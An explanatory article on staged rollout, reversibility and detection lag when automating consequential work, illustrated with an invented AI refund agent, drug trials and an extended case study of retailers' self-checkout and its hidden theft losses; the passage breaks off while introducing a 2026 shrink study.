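# Staged Rollout and Reversibility in Automating Consequential Work

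## What are staged rollout and reversibility?

Staged rollout is the practice of giving a new system a growing share of the work, deciding at each step whether to continue, hold or go back. Reversibility is how fully and how easily an organisation can undo a change. Staged rollout protects an organisation only while it can still undo the current step.

Rolling out a new system in stages makes sense because some failures appear only once it is doing real work. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company's engineers release software, explains that a test environment never quite matches the live service and tests rarely cover every situation, so some defects get through. By the time anyone finds them, the system has been working for a while, and the damage depends on how much work it had and how much of the result someone can undo. Self-checkout in shops is the main historical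 case of a handover whose losses were slow to appear.

### A firm that settles refunds

In this invented example, a firm settles 10,000 refund claims a week with 40 clerks, so each clerk handles 250. Labour costs €4 per claim, or €40,000 a week. The clerks get 2% of claims wrong by paying someone who is owed nothing, refusing someone who is owed a refund, or sending the wrong amount. Each error costs €60 on average, so the 200 errors a week cost €12,000.

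An AI agent would settle a claim for €0.40. At 10,000 claims a week, that comes to €4,000, a saving of €36,000 on labour. A manager sees this saving first, but nobody yet knows the agent's error rate.

Suppose it turns out to be 10%, and that six weeks pass before anyone notices. The extra loss from errors is

L = N × s × (e − e₀) × c × T

where N is the number of claims a week, s the share that the agent handles, e its error rate, e₀ the clerks' error rate, c the cost of a wrong settlement, and T the number of weeks until somebody finds out and stops it. If the agent has the whole workload (s = 1), the firm loses 10,000 × 0.08 × €60 × 6 = €288,000. The labour saving over the same six weeks is €216,000, and the accounts show it at once. If the agent has 5% of the claims, the extra loss is €14,400. Whatever the firm recovers later, for instance by getting a wrong payment back, comes off c.

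This is crude because it treats every error as equally serious and ignores customers who leave. But Google's engineers use the same proportional reasoning. In their example, a release that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but most agents plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator. Here, an *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through several steps and acts on other systems. The refund firm's agent reads the claim, looks up the order, applies the rules and sends the money. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, that a minor early mistake can cascade into high-impact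 actions. For example, if the agent misreads an order number, it can pay the wrong person two steps later.

*Consequential work* is work in which errors cost money or harm people's rights, health or safety, and are often discovered late. It includes settling refund claims but usually not summarising internal meetings.

A *staged rollout* can widen by adding users, systems or tools, as well as cases. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding agents in October 2025, it began with its own employees. It limited the agents to low-risk systems and left out the connectors that link an agent to further tools. According to IMDA, the plan is to include developers in other agencies next, then outside vendors and contractors. A *gate* is the written condition that the system must meet before it moves from one stage to the next. The refund firm might write that the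 agent moves from 5% of claims to 20% only when a complete check of 1,000 of its settlements, chosen at random, finds no more than 20 wrong.

Before the agent handles live claims, it can run in *shadow mode*, working on real cases while its outputs have no effect. The refund agent would decide each claim in parallel with a clerk, and only the clerk's decision would count. A British hospital study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used the same arrangement. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's outputs, which the researchers reviewed afterwards. In medicine this is called "silent" evaluation, as *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* explains. Shadow mode can record what the agent would have decided, but it can't show how customers would react, because they never receive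 the agent's decision.

A *canary release* gives the new system a small share of live work first, so that faults appear while they can affect only a few cases. At the refund firm, that could be 500 of the 10,000 weekly claims. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a real support agent whose developers release each new version at a 1–5% share and watch metrics including its error rate and how often it passes a conversation to a person.

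The claims that stay with the clerks form the *comparison group*, the cases, sites or teams that an organisation keeps on the old process to compare results. Without one, a bad canary is easy to miss. If the agent gets 10% of its 500 claims wrong, the firm's overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%, which could be mistaken for a bad month. Comparing the agent's 10% error rate with the clerks' 2% makes the problem clear. Google's engineers also warn against comparing the whole system before and after a change, because many other things change over time. For example, if the release is on a Monday, the comparison may be between a working day and a weekend.

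*Rollback* is the return to an earlier version or to the old process, as when the firm sends every claim back to the clerks. Returning to the old process requires a *fallback*, meaning the people, skills and procedures that can take the work back. At the refund firm, these include clerks who still settle claims every week and know the current rules. *Detection lag*, the T in the formula, is the time between a failure and its discovery. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim in March and the customer complains in May, the lag is two months. If the customer never complains, the firm may never discover the mistake.

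### Actions, deployments and organisations

Switching off an automated system reverses its deployment, but it may not reverse the actions the system has already taken or the changes the organisation has made around it. People who call an automation project reversible usually mean only that they can switch the system off.

Individual actions vary widely in how easily they can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that books meetings, which are easy to rebook, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. If the refund firm makes a wrong payment, it can try to recover the money. This is an example of *compensation*, a later action that offsets an effect that can't be erased. A wrong refusal may be harder to put right, because the customer may have gone to a competitor.

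Deployments are the easiest level to reverse, at least in principle. If the old version is still running, engineers can reroute the work to it. They can also reverse a deployment partially. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on updating AI components in systems such as robots, distinguishes immediate removal from demotion to shadow mode and from restriction to lower-risk settings. Lonkar (2026) is more cautious in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, because an agent may have changed its own stored memory. Reversal can then mean restoring a snapshot, and Lonkar wants organisations to test the whole recovery procedure in advance. Even a perfect restoration does not undo what the agent has already done to the outside world.

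An ordinary software failure shows that undoing damage can take much longer than stopping its cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It hit machines that were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC and disrupted 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Each device then had to be repaired by hand, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online as of 29 July, ten days after the update. The company said it would release such updates gradually in future, starting with a canary.

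Organisations recover even more slowly. An organisation here includes its staff and their skills, its supplier contracts, and its customers' habits. IMDA warns that when agents take over entry-level tasks, new staff lose the work they used to learn from, and that people may become unable to run a critical process by hand when the agent fails.

Suppose the refund firm hands everything to the agent and keeps 4 of its 40 clerks. A year later it concludes that the agent is unfit for the work and switches it off, which takes a minute. The firm receives 10,000 claims the following week, and the four clerks settle 1,000. If the firm can recruit and train three clerks a month, it needs a year to get back to 40, and by then it has a backlog of roughly 250,000 claims. Forty clerks can only keep pace with new claims, and ten more working only on the backlog would need about two more years to clear it.

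The hiring rate is invented, like the other figures, and a real firm would respond to the growing backlog by paying a contractor or leaving the faulty agent running on the simplest claims. Either would shorten the three years but add costs that the €0.40 doesn't include. The agent's supplier may also keep billing the firm until the contract ends, and customers used to getting an answer in seconds will dislike waiting weeks.

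### Where the practice comes from

The software version of staged rollout is called a canary release, after the caged canaries that miners carried underground because toxic gas would kill the birds first. Engineers install the new version where no users can reach it, route a few users to it, then more, and route them all back to the old version if something goes wrong. *Canary Release* (2014), a reference entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a practice that engineers had already been using for some time and that is also called "phased" or "incremental" rollout. It refers readers to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* for a description. In the entry's example, Facebook used several canaries in a row and let only its own employees see the first.

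Medicine has more at stake and more formal stages. The US rule on testing new drugs, *Phases of an investigation* in the online federal code (eCFR), describes three phases that generally run in sequence. Phase 1 tests how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and tests whether the drug's overall benefits outweigh its risks.

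The numbers grow partly because rare harms need many cases to appear. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, Phase 3 trials are larger and longer, and so more likely to reveal side effects that earlier phases missed. The same holds for refunds. A fault that strikes one claim in 10,000 would turn up about once a week at full volume, but about once in twenty weeks if the agent handled 5% of the claims. A small first stage handles few claims, which limits the harm a fault can do but also makes rare faults unlikely to appear, so one stage is seldom enough.

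Clinical trials also stop many drugs from advancing. According to the FDA, about a third of drugs in Phase 2 move on to Phase 3, and 25–30% of those in Phase 3 move past it.

Two trials that went badly, both reviewed in *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), show what the stages depend on. In 2006 researchers in London gave the antibody TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, at 1/500 of a dose that animals had tolerated. All six ended up in intensive care with multi-organ failure. The group was small, as a first stage should be, but the researchers did not wait long enough between volunteers to watch for side effects. The sixth volunteer received the drug after the first had already begun to react.

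Detection lag was the problem in the trials of fialuridine, a drug against hepatitis B. A pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage on initial examination. In the thirteenth week of the next phase, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity, and the researchers stopped the trial for everyone. Seven more patients fell severely ill after they had stopped taking the drug. Five of them died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants. The pilot had been shorter than the time the harm took to appear, and once it appeared, stopping the drug was too late to prevent severe illness in most of the patients who developed it.

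A disciplined staged rollout requires more than going slowly. The people running it write down the conditions in advance, measure against them, and give someone the authority to stop. For AI agents, Lonkar calls for criteria fixed before the canary starts, a record of what happened during it, and an explicit statement of when to stop and who has the authority to do so. Lonkar supports the proposal with argument and simulation but no trial on a working agent.

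There is also little evidence from practice, even in medicine, where one might expect the most. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials of AI and a lack of clear guidelines for them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of what happens to medical AI after it is developed, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

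The authority to stop is probably the hardest part to maintain in practice, because whoever runs the project usually wants it to continue. Drug trials address this with an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews the results as they come in and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) describes. The sponsor still makes the final decision. The refund firm could go further by authorizing one person with no stake in the €36,000 a week to send every claim back to the clerks without asking anybody.

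## What happened when shops adopted self-checkout?

Self-checkout spread slowly over more than thirty years. *Self-checkout may be faster for shoppers, but it comes at a cost* (Broderick, 2026) reports that it now handles more than half of transactions in stores that offer it. Since 2023, Dollar General, Target, Walmart and the British grocer Booths have all cut it back, but each kept it in at least some stores. Dollar General made the largest cutback in only a few months, partly because its machines could also work as staffed tills.

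### From trials to standard equipment

At a staffed till, a trained cashier scans each item, looks up the ones without a barcode, notices when something is wrong and takes the payment. Self-checkout automates only part of this work and gives most of it to untrained customers, while one employee watches several machines and steps in when there is a problem. An early version automated even less, and customers scanned their own shopping, then took a receipt to a cashier to pay.

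Retailers hoped self-checkout would save on labour and shorten queues. But as early as 1987, Donald Dufek, a vice president at the supermarket chain Kroger, told a newspaper that it took shoppers longer, though it felt faster because they were doing the scanning, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026).

Self-checkout can shorten queues even if each customer takes longer to check out. Suppose a cashier serves a customer in two minutes, and the same customer takes four minutes at a self-checkout machine. One cashier then serves 30 customers an hour, while six machines with one attendant serve 90, and the shop pays one wage either way. This calculation assumes that one attendant can handle every problem at six machines, and it leaves out the value of items that customers fail to scan.

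For years few chains went beyond trials. According to an early report in Supermarket News, Pathmark, A&P and a division of Kroger tested self-scanning but did not adopt it widely. Optimal Robotics introduced its self-checkout machines in 1995. About six years later its president, Henry Karp, told Supermarket News that the machines had handled 350 million transactions and that self-checkout had become a necessity for grocers.

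Karp was selling the machines, but grocers had their own reasons to buy them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Call it the real express lane* reported in June 2001 that grocers were struggling to hire cashiers and baggers. A marketing professor also told the newspaper that shoppers were making about three trips a week, often for a few packaged items.

By November 2003 the supermarket chain Albertsons had bought 4,000 self-checkout machines to install the following year, almost quadrupling its total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers*. Kroger had self-checkout in about 300 of its 2,300 stores. Albertsons and other chains denied that they wanted to replace workers. They planned to move clerks to the bakery, deli, floral and meat counters, where staff could get to know customers and influence what they bought.

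These aims call for different measurements. A chain that wants lower labour costs should track its wage bill, one that can't find cashiers should track its unfilled shifts, and one that wants better service should track its queues and deli sales. A store could improve on all of these measures while customers took more goods without paying.

Self-checkout accounted for 30% of transactions by 2021, almost double its share in 2018, according to a survey by the industry group FMI cited in *Dollar General yanks self-checkout in almost 10,000 stores* (Morris, 2024). A chain can add machines for years without ever deciding whether to continue, so gradual growth doesn't necessarily mean a staged rollout.

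### Dollar General

Dollar General, an American discount chain with about 20,000 stores, adopted self-checkout quickly. In 2022 it tested stores with only self-checkout, according to Grocery Dive. It also extended self-checkout to more than 11,000 stores that year, according to Estrada (2025), in *Dollar General CFO says shoplifting problem is ‘well in our control’*. By March 2024 more than 14,000 stores had it.

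The company's *shrink* was growing too. Shrink is the gap between the stock a shop should have and the stock it counts, usually given as a share of sales. Theft, damage and scanning mistakes all contribute. On a call with investors on 14 March 2024 (*Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024), Dollar General reported that shrink had worsened by more than 100 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, both in the last quarter of its 2023 financial year and over the full year. On that quarter's sales of $9.9 billion, 100 basis points is $99 million.

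On the same call, chief executive Todd Vasos said the company had begun converting some or all of the self-checkout machines in about 9,000 stores to staffed tills, and was limiting self-checkout to five items in the other stores that had it. By the middle of the year, it would remove self-checkout completely from more than 300 stores with the highest shrink. Estrada reports that Dollar General had used AI software to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the stores where theft and scanning errors were worst.

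By the next call, on 30 May, the company had finished the 9,000 conversions and carried out about 3,000 more (Dollar General, *DG Q1 2024 Earnings Call*, 2024). It planned to keep self-checkout in a limited number of stores, mostly busy ones with low shrink. Vasos linked the extra conversions to continuing losses and to how smoothly the first 9,000 had gone. *Dollar General's self-checkout exit is bigger than expected* (Wilson, 2024) attributes them to feedback that shoppers wanted an employee at the front of the store, which may also have been a reason.

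Shrink was still getting worse that spring. Dollar General reported an improvement in its *DG Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2025) and a larger one in its *DG Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Financial quarter | Date of call | Self-checkout at the time of the call | Shrink compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2023 | 14 March 2024 | More than 14,000 stores equipped, about 9,000 conversions starting | More than 100 basis points worse |
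| First, 2024 | 30 May 2024 | About 12,000 stores converted | 59 basis points worse |
| Fourth, 2024 | 13 March 2025 | A limited number of stores still offering it | 68 basis points better |
| Second, 2025 | 28 August 2025 | A limited number of stores still offering it | 108 basis points better |

Each figure compares a quarter with the same quarter a year before, so the figures can't be added together. The improvement of 68 basis points at the end of 2024 reversed at most about two-thirds of the deterioration in the same quarter of 2023. The improvement of 108 basis points in the second quarter of 2025 was worth about $116 million on sales of $10.7 billion.

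The improvement was also slow to appear. Kelly Dilts, then the chief financial officer, reminded investors in August 2025 that any effort to reduce shrink takes a full year to show properly in the accounts. If losses take as long to show as savings do, a company that installs machines in thousands of stores within a year will have most of them running before its accounts properly show the losses.

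### Why the retreat was cheap

Dollar General could bring back staffed tills in 9,000 stores within a few months partly because it didn't have to replace the equipment. Vasos told investors in March 2024 that the company had chosen machines that could switch from self-checkout to assisted checkout.

Dollar General's stores also still had staffed registers, and in the quarter before the announcement the company had finished adding $150 million of store labour, partly to put more employees at the front of stores. If it had first cut its store staff as deeply as the refund firm cut its clerks, it would have had 9,000 stores with working registers and too few people to run them.

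Pulling back from self-checkout still cost money. Retail labour rose as a share of sales in the last quarter of 2024. Dilts warned that labour costs in early 2025 would compare badly with early 2024, when most stores still had self-checkout. She gave no separate figure for the cost of staffing the tills, so it is unclear whether the savings from lower shrink exceeded that cost.

### How much of the improvement came from removing self-checkout?

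Dollar General changed much else in the same period. It cut the stock in its stores, which left less to steal or lose. By the end of the first quarter of 2024, inventory per store was 9.5% lower than a year earlier, and inventory of goods other than everyday consumables was 22.5% lower. The company was also dropping up to 1,000 product lines and, where losses were high, taking frequently lost items off the shelves.

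The company also changed how it managed its stores. It spent the $150 million for extra labour on shifts devoted to managing inventory as well as on staff at the tills. It expanded bonus schemes that rewarded store managers for reducing shrink, and added more than 140 district managers, so each oversaw about 15% fewer stores. Staff turnover fell at every level of its store operations, and the company had found that turnover among store managers was correlated with shrink.

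Dollar General told investors in August 2025 that shrink had also improved in stores that never had self-checkout. Removing machines can't explain that improvement, so some of the other measures must have worked, or conditions must have become easier for every store.

These stores are the closest thing in the case to a comparison group, but Dilts did not say how much they had improved. If, for example, their shrink fell by 60 basis points and shrink in the converted stores fell by 120, the conversion would explain about half the fall in the converted stores. Even that estimate could be too high for the 300 stores with the highest shrink, because a store that has just had an unusually bad year will often do better in the next one, whatever its managers change.

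Removing self-checkout probably helped. Dilts listed it first among the causes and called it a big tailwind, and the timing fits. But the company was trying to reduce its losses and had good reason to try everything at once. An experiment would have required changing one thing at a time or keeping self-checkout in some similar stores, and the company would have kept losing money in those stores while it waited for the answer.

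### Smaller retreats at other chains

Other chains scaled back self-checkout much less. Morris reports that Target announced a ten-item limit for self-checkout in most of its 2,000 US stores from 17 March 2024, after testing the limit in some of them. Target said self-checkout had been twice as fast in the test stores. But self-checkout is bound to be faster when customers have fewer items, and the figure doesn't show how long customers with more than ten items waited at other checkouts.

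Walmart removed self-checkout machines from three stores in New Mexico in autumn 2023. Booths, a grocery chain in northern England, ended most of its self-checkout that November, saying customers had a better experience when employees bagged the groceries. Such explanations are weak evidence of a company's motives, since few shops want to accuse their customers of theft.

A chain can also keep its self-checkout machines and give staff a larger role in running them, as Walmart, Costco and Kroger have all done, according to TechSpot. This gives up some of the labour saving in return for more supervision.

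Amazon tried to eliminate the checkout. In shops with its Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors record what customers take from the shelves, and customers leave without scanning anything. TechSpot reports that Amazon opened grocery stores without cashiers in 2022 and abandoned the idea two years later, after admitting that it had shifted the work to remote cashiers in India.

Amazon disputed this description in 2024. It said the remote workers mainly labelled video to train the system, and checked only the small minority of visits in which the software could not confidently determine what a customer had bought.

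The two accounts disagree about how much of the work the software did, but in both, people outside the shop did some of it. Their wages are part of the system's cost, so counting only the savings from having fewer cashiers would make the system look cheaper than it was.

### Long Beach's staffing law

Long Beach, California, passed a law on how much supervision self-checkout needs. The city council approved the ordinance on 12 August 2025 to improve public safety and reduce retail theft, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2025). In a memo before the vote, city staff wrote that they knew of no other city with such a law (City of Long Beach, 2025).

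The ordinance covers grocery stores and drugstores and took effect on 21 September 2025. A store must have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines, and that employee may have no other duties while supervising them (California Workplace Law Blog, 2025). It must also keep at least one ordinary till open. Customers may take no more than 15 items through self-checkout, and may not use it for certain products that the store locks up, according to Retail Customer Experience's *California ordinance limits self-checkout use in Long Beach* (2025).

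Within days, stores had closed most self-checkout lanes in Long Beach, including those at four Vons supermarkets, according to KABC's *Self-checkout at some Long Beach stores closed due to new staffing ordinance* (25 September 2025).

In August 2026 the city published a memo on the law's first year, for which staff had surveyed 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten of the 13 stores had closed all their self-checkout lanes, and the other three had restricted theirs, the Long Beach Post reported. Retailers complained of longer queues and fewer open lanes. Some were considering the law when deciding whether to open more stores in the city.

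The staffing ratio may not have been the main reason for the closures. In the invented example above, six machines would need two attendants instead of one, but would still serve 45 customers an hour per attendant, compared with a cashier's 30. Real speeds may differ, but the retailers complained most about the complexity of the rules. Staff had to step in when customers brought locked items to the machines. The 15-item limit was hard to apply because individually counted produce and bottle deposits could add lines to the bill. Stores also worried about a provision that lets people sue over alleged violations.

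Labour representatives, by contrast, told the city that workloads were lighter, service was better and stores were safer, and they recommended the law to other cities. Several operators agreed that there were now more staff around the checkouts, which was one of the law's aims.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the memo summarises their opinions without giving the stores' raw answers. Longer queues and a feeling of safety don't show whether theft fell. The city could learn more by comparing losses at its stores with losses at branches of the same chains in nearby cities, before and after September 2025.

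Other governments have gone ahead anyway. Costa Mesa, also in California, brought in a similar ordinance on 20 April 2026, and its council will review the effects in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance* (2026). A fixed review date makes the law easier to change, although the city would need figures from before the law to judge its effects.

Rhode Island has passed the first statewide law on how grocery stores run self-checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Self-Checkout Rules Could Reshape Store Tech Spending* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a grocery store must keep one staffed till open for every three self-checkout machines in use, and anyone assigned to watch the machines must have no other duties. The till requirement keeps part of the old process running alongside the new one, so stores still have staff who know how to do the work.

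### Self-checkout in 2026

Retailers' plans suggest that self-checkout will grow more slowly. TechSpot reports that 36% of retail operators in a 2026 survey planned to invest in it, down seven percentage points from a year earlier. Self-checkout was the least popular technology in the survey and the only one in which interest had fallen.

The figure comes from Toast's *The 2026 Voice of the Retail Industry Survey* (2026). Toast sells checkout systems to shops and restaurants, so it has a commercial interest in what retailers buy. In April it surveyed 340 operators of convenience stores, bottle shops and groceries, without telling them who was asking. None had more than 16 locations (The Shelby Report, 2026), so the survey leaves out the large chains whose retreats from self-checkout made the news.

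The fall is also small for a survey of this size. If the 2025 sample was about as large and both were random, chance alone would produce a difference of seven points or more about one time in sixteen. And a shop that doesn't plan to buy machines this year may be happy with the ones it has. The survey shows only that fewer small operators intend to spend more on self-checkout, not that retailers are pulling back from it, as TechSpot claimed in its headline.

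Customers still use the machines. Even Dollar General described adoption as high on the call where it announced the conversions. Many customers choose self-checkout, particularly when they have only a few things to buy, but high use doesn't prove that people prefer it, because a store can push customers towards it by leaving its other tills unstaffed. In Long Beach, retailers reported that customers were unhappy with the longer lines after the machines closed.

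## Why did retailers miss the losses from self-checkout?

Retailers missed the losses mainly because they relied on stock counts, which come late and don't show why goods are missing. Savings on cashiers' wages, by contrast, appear in the next payroll.

Retailers had little warning from early research. In *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (2011), Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, found that the data then available suggested self-checkout had little effect on shrink. He and a colleague, Matt Hopkins, later studied nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015 and found significantly higher losses, according to ASIS's *Crime of Opportunity*. By then, some large chains had been installing machines for more than a decade.

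### What a stock count shows

To measure shrink, a retailer first works out its book stock, meaning the goods it should have. ECR Europe's *Measuring Retail Shrink*, a 2004 paper from a group of retailers and manufacturers, gives the calculation:

book stock = last count + (purchases + transfers in) − (sales + transfers out)

Employees then count the stock. Suppose a shop counted 100 jars of coffee in January and has since recorded a delivery of 50 and sales of 60. It should have 90 jars, but employees find 84. A customer may have taken the other six through self-checkout without scanning them, but the count would also be 84 if a shoplifter or an employee had stolen them, or if the supplier had delivered 44 jars and billed for 50.

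Some checkout mistakes make stock records inaccurate without losing the shop any money at first. A customer who buys three flavours of cat food may scan one tin three times. The shop receives the right amount, but its records now overstate its stock of two flavours, and it may reorder them too late. Beck (2018), in *Self-checkout in Retail*, includes the resulting lost sales among the costs of self-checkout but could not quantify them.

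Industry surveys often divide shrink into customer theft, staff theft, supplier fraud and administrative error. Beck argued in ASIS's *Redefining Loss* (2017), an article for security managers, that these surveys only record what retailers think the causes are, and that dividing up a stock-count figure this way always involves "a high degree of guesswork and personal prejudice".

Stock counts are also infrequent. Most retailers that answered ECR Europe's survey counted twice a year, and most of the others counted once. Fewer than 14% gathered data at least every five weeks. In 2018, Beck still described annual counts as common. If a shop counts once a year and loses goods at a steady rate, a loss goes undetected for six months on average.

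The first annual count after a store installs self-checkout can also understate the added losses. Suppose a supermarket sells $20 million of goods a year and has shrink of 0.67%, or $134,000. Self-checkout then adds 50 basis points, or $100,000 a year. If the store installs the machines six months before the count, the count includes only $50,000 of the extra loss, and shrink for the year is 0.92%. A manager could attribute the increase to a few bad deliveries or a gang of shoplifters. The first count to cover a full year of self-checkout comes 18 months after installation.

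ECR Europe recommended monthly counts for products with exceptional losses. That would help if thieves mainly took products such as razor blades or spirits, but self-checkout losses are spread across far more products. One British grocer gave Beck a list of the 486,000 unscanned items that its checks had found in a year. They came from 52,000 products, an average of about nine items per product across the whole chain. Reusable carrier bags, loose bananas and milk appeared most often, but the top 20 products made up only 6% of the total.

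### Who was responsible for the losses?

A retailer can estimate the labour saving before it buys any machines. Retail Customer Experience reports a vendor-sponsored estimate that self-service frees about four employees per store, worth about $184,000 a year. Many retailers move those employees to other work, so they don't save all of that in cash. But a manager can still put that one large figure in a business case, and the loss-prevention staff usually had no comparable figure for losses.

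Shrink was also easy to blame on someone else. According to ASIS, store managers doubted the figures and suspected the supply chain of passing its own losses on to them. If a company judged a store on its waste, some of that waste could be recorded as shrink instead. Once a company had budgeted for a loss, people often treated it as an ordinary cost. One retailer tried to convert as many losses as possible into costs because "it's then not on my agenda anymore".

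For the 2018 study, Beck interviewed 73 people at 13 retailers and two technology companies. At one retailer, "there was no conversation about risk when the technology was first brought in". Everyone there knew that self-checkout caused some loss, but because nobody had measured it properly, it was "one of those numbers that the Operations Team could dismiss or refute". Someone at another company complained that its development team "won't believe data which might show that losses have gone up". Beck found that the people in charge of introducing self-checkout had often taken the lack of data as permission to go ahead.

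These recollections may be shaped by hindsight, but many retailers still lacked the data four years later. Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, surveyed 93 retailers that accounted for about 13% of the world's retail sales. On average, they estimated that self-checkout caused 20% of their unexplained store losses, but only about a third had done any research to check. Those that had checked put the share at 23%.

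### Two ways to audit a shopping trip

The best evidence on how much ordinary checks miss comes from Scan and Go, a system in which customers use a handheld scanner to scan goods as they pick them up, then pay at the end. An employee can check the trolley before the customer pays, so the shop can measure mistakes directly.

Five of the 13 retailers in the 2018 study gave Beck data on 140 million Scan and Go trips. They had audited about 17 million of these, mostly by re-scanning a few items from each trolley. One grocer also ran *random full audits*, re-scanning every item from about one trip in 5,000, chosen at random whether or not anything looked wrong.

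| | Partial audits | Random full audits |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers | Five | One |
| Trips audited | About 17 million | Nearly 20,000 |
| Items checked | A few per trip | All |
| Trips with at least one error | 2.88% | 43.4% |
| Net loss as a share of Scan and Go sales | 0.31% | 4.68% |

The net loss is the value of the items that customers failed to scan, minus the value of those they scanned too often.

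Partial audits miss most errors because the employee doesn't check most of the items. If one item in a trolley of 100 is unscanned and the employee re-scans five at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. Employees may instead take whatever is on top, and a thief can put the unpaid item at the bottom. Employees are even less likely to notice that a customer has scanned something twice, because they would have to re-scan the whole trolley to be sure.

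Checking too few items probably explains only part of the difference. Suppose a typical trolley holds 30 items and the employee re-scans five. If 43.4% of trolleys contained exactly one unscanned item, partial audits would find an error in about 7% of trolleys, more than twice the 2.88% they did find. How employees chose the items could account for some of the rest. So could differences between the retailers, since the full audits came from only one of them and its customers may have been unusually careless. Chance can't explain much, because in a random sample of 20,000 it would rarely shift the result by as much as one percentage point. A retailer could get a clearer answer by doing a partial audit and then a full one on the same trolleys.

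The 43.4% also sounds worse than it is, because even a low error rate per item makes at least one error likely in a large trip. If customers made an error on one item in 50, the chance of at least one error in a trip of *n* items would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33% for 20 items and 87% for 100. Beck's estimates for trips of those sizes are close to these.

The 4.68% loss estimate is less certain than the 43.4% error rate from which Beck calculated it. It is about 15 times the partial-audit loss, just as 43.4% is about 15 times the partial-audit error rate of 2.88%, so it appears to be the partial-audit loss scaled up by the same factor. That would be right only if the errors that partial audits missed were as costly as those they caught. But an employee who checks five items is more likely to catch a customer with ten unscanned items than a customer with one. The errors that partial audits caught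 were therefore probably costlier than those they missed, and 4.68% is probably too high.

Another comparison suggests that the partial audits missed most of the loss. Scan and Go accounted for 2.82% of transactions at the five retailers. At that level of use, Beck's partial-audit figures imply about 2 basis points of extra shrink for a whole store, and the full-audit figures imply about 29. The one retailer that compared its stores found shrink of 0.93% in those that offered Scan and Go and 0.79% in the others, a difference of 14 basis points. This evidence is weak because few of the retailer's stores offered Scan and Go.

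In 2017 Beck wrote that the continuing cost of measuring unscanned items would probably be prohibitive for most retailers. Random sampling makes measuring them much cheaper. If a full re-scan takes five minutes, 20,000 re-scans take about 1,700 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for one employee across the whole chain.

### Stores with and without machines

Shops don't routinely audit customers who scan everything at a fixed machine at the end of the trip, so Beck had to rely on other evidence, including comparisons of shrink in stores with and without the machines.

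At three grocery chains, losses were between 33% and 147% higher in stores with self-checkout machines than in stores without them. The highest figure came from only 32 stores, whose machines didn't weigh the bagged goods to check them against the scans. At the same chain, losses were 52% higher in 740 stores whose machines did weigh the goods. At a fourth chain, which didn't sell groceries, losses were only 8% higher. Each of its stores with self-checkout had at most four machines, and a supervisor watched them closely.

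Close supervision may explain the low figure, but the type of goods may also explain it. Customers outside grocery shops probably buy fewer things at a time and have no loose produce to enter as a cheaper item. Beck also warned that the stores may not have been well matched. If a chain put its first machines in busy city stores that already had more theft, a comparison like this would overstate the losses the machines caused.

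Beck had other data, with different weaknesses. At two retailers with about 2,000 stores between them, shrink was higher where a larger share of transactions went through self-checkout. Video-based estimates from two other retailers, covering €72 billion of self-checkout sales, put unscanned goods at 0.44% of those sales. Both of these retailers had switched off their weighing systems, which probably raised the figure, but the figure left out losses from customers who entered the wrong product or walked off without paying.

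Beck estimated, as a rule of thumb, that each 1% of sales that goes through fixed self-checkout machines adds about 1 basis point to shrink. The video data supported only 0.44 of a basis point. Beck added the rest by judgement, partly to allow for kinds of loss that the data left out.

For a grocer that puts half its sales through self-checkout, the rule gives

50 × 1 = 50 basis points of extra shrink

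67 + 50 = 117 basis points in total

50 ÷ 67 ≈ 75% more shrink

The 67 basis points are an average for the grocery industry that presumably includes some stores that already had self-checkout, so the sum may count part of the loss twice. The percentage increase also depends heavily on the starting level of shrink. In the 2022 report, Beck applied the same rule to a grocer with shrink of 150 basis points, where adding 50 raises shrink by only about a third.

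### What retailers knew by 2026

The largest study so far, led by Matt Hopkins and commissioned by the industry research group ECR Retail Loss, came out in June 2026. The 39 retailers that took part have a combined turnover of €1 trillion. According to the University of Leicester, 54% of transactions in stores with self-checkout now go through it. Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, adds that these account for only 41% of sales, because customers with a lot of shopping are more likely to go to a cashier.

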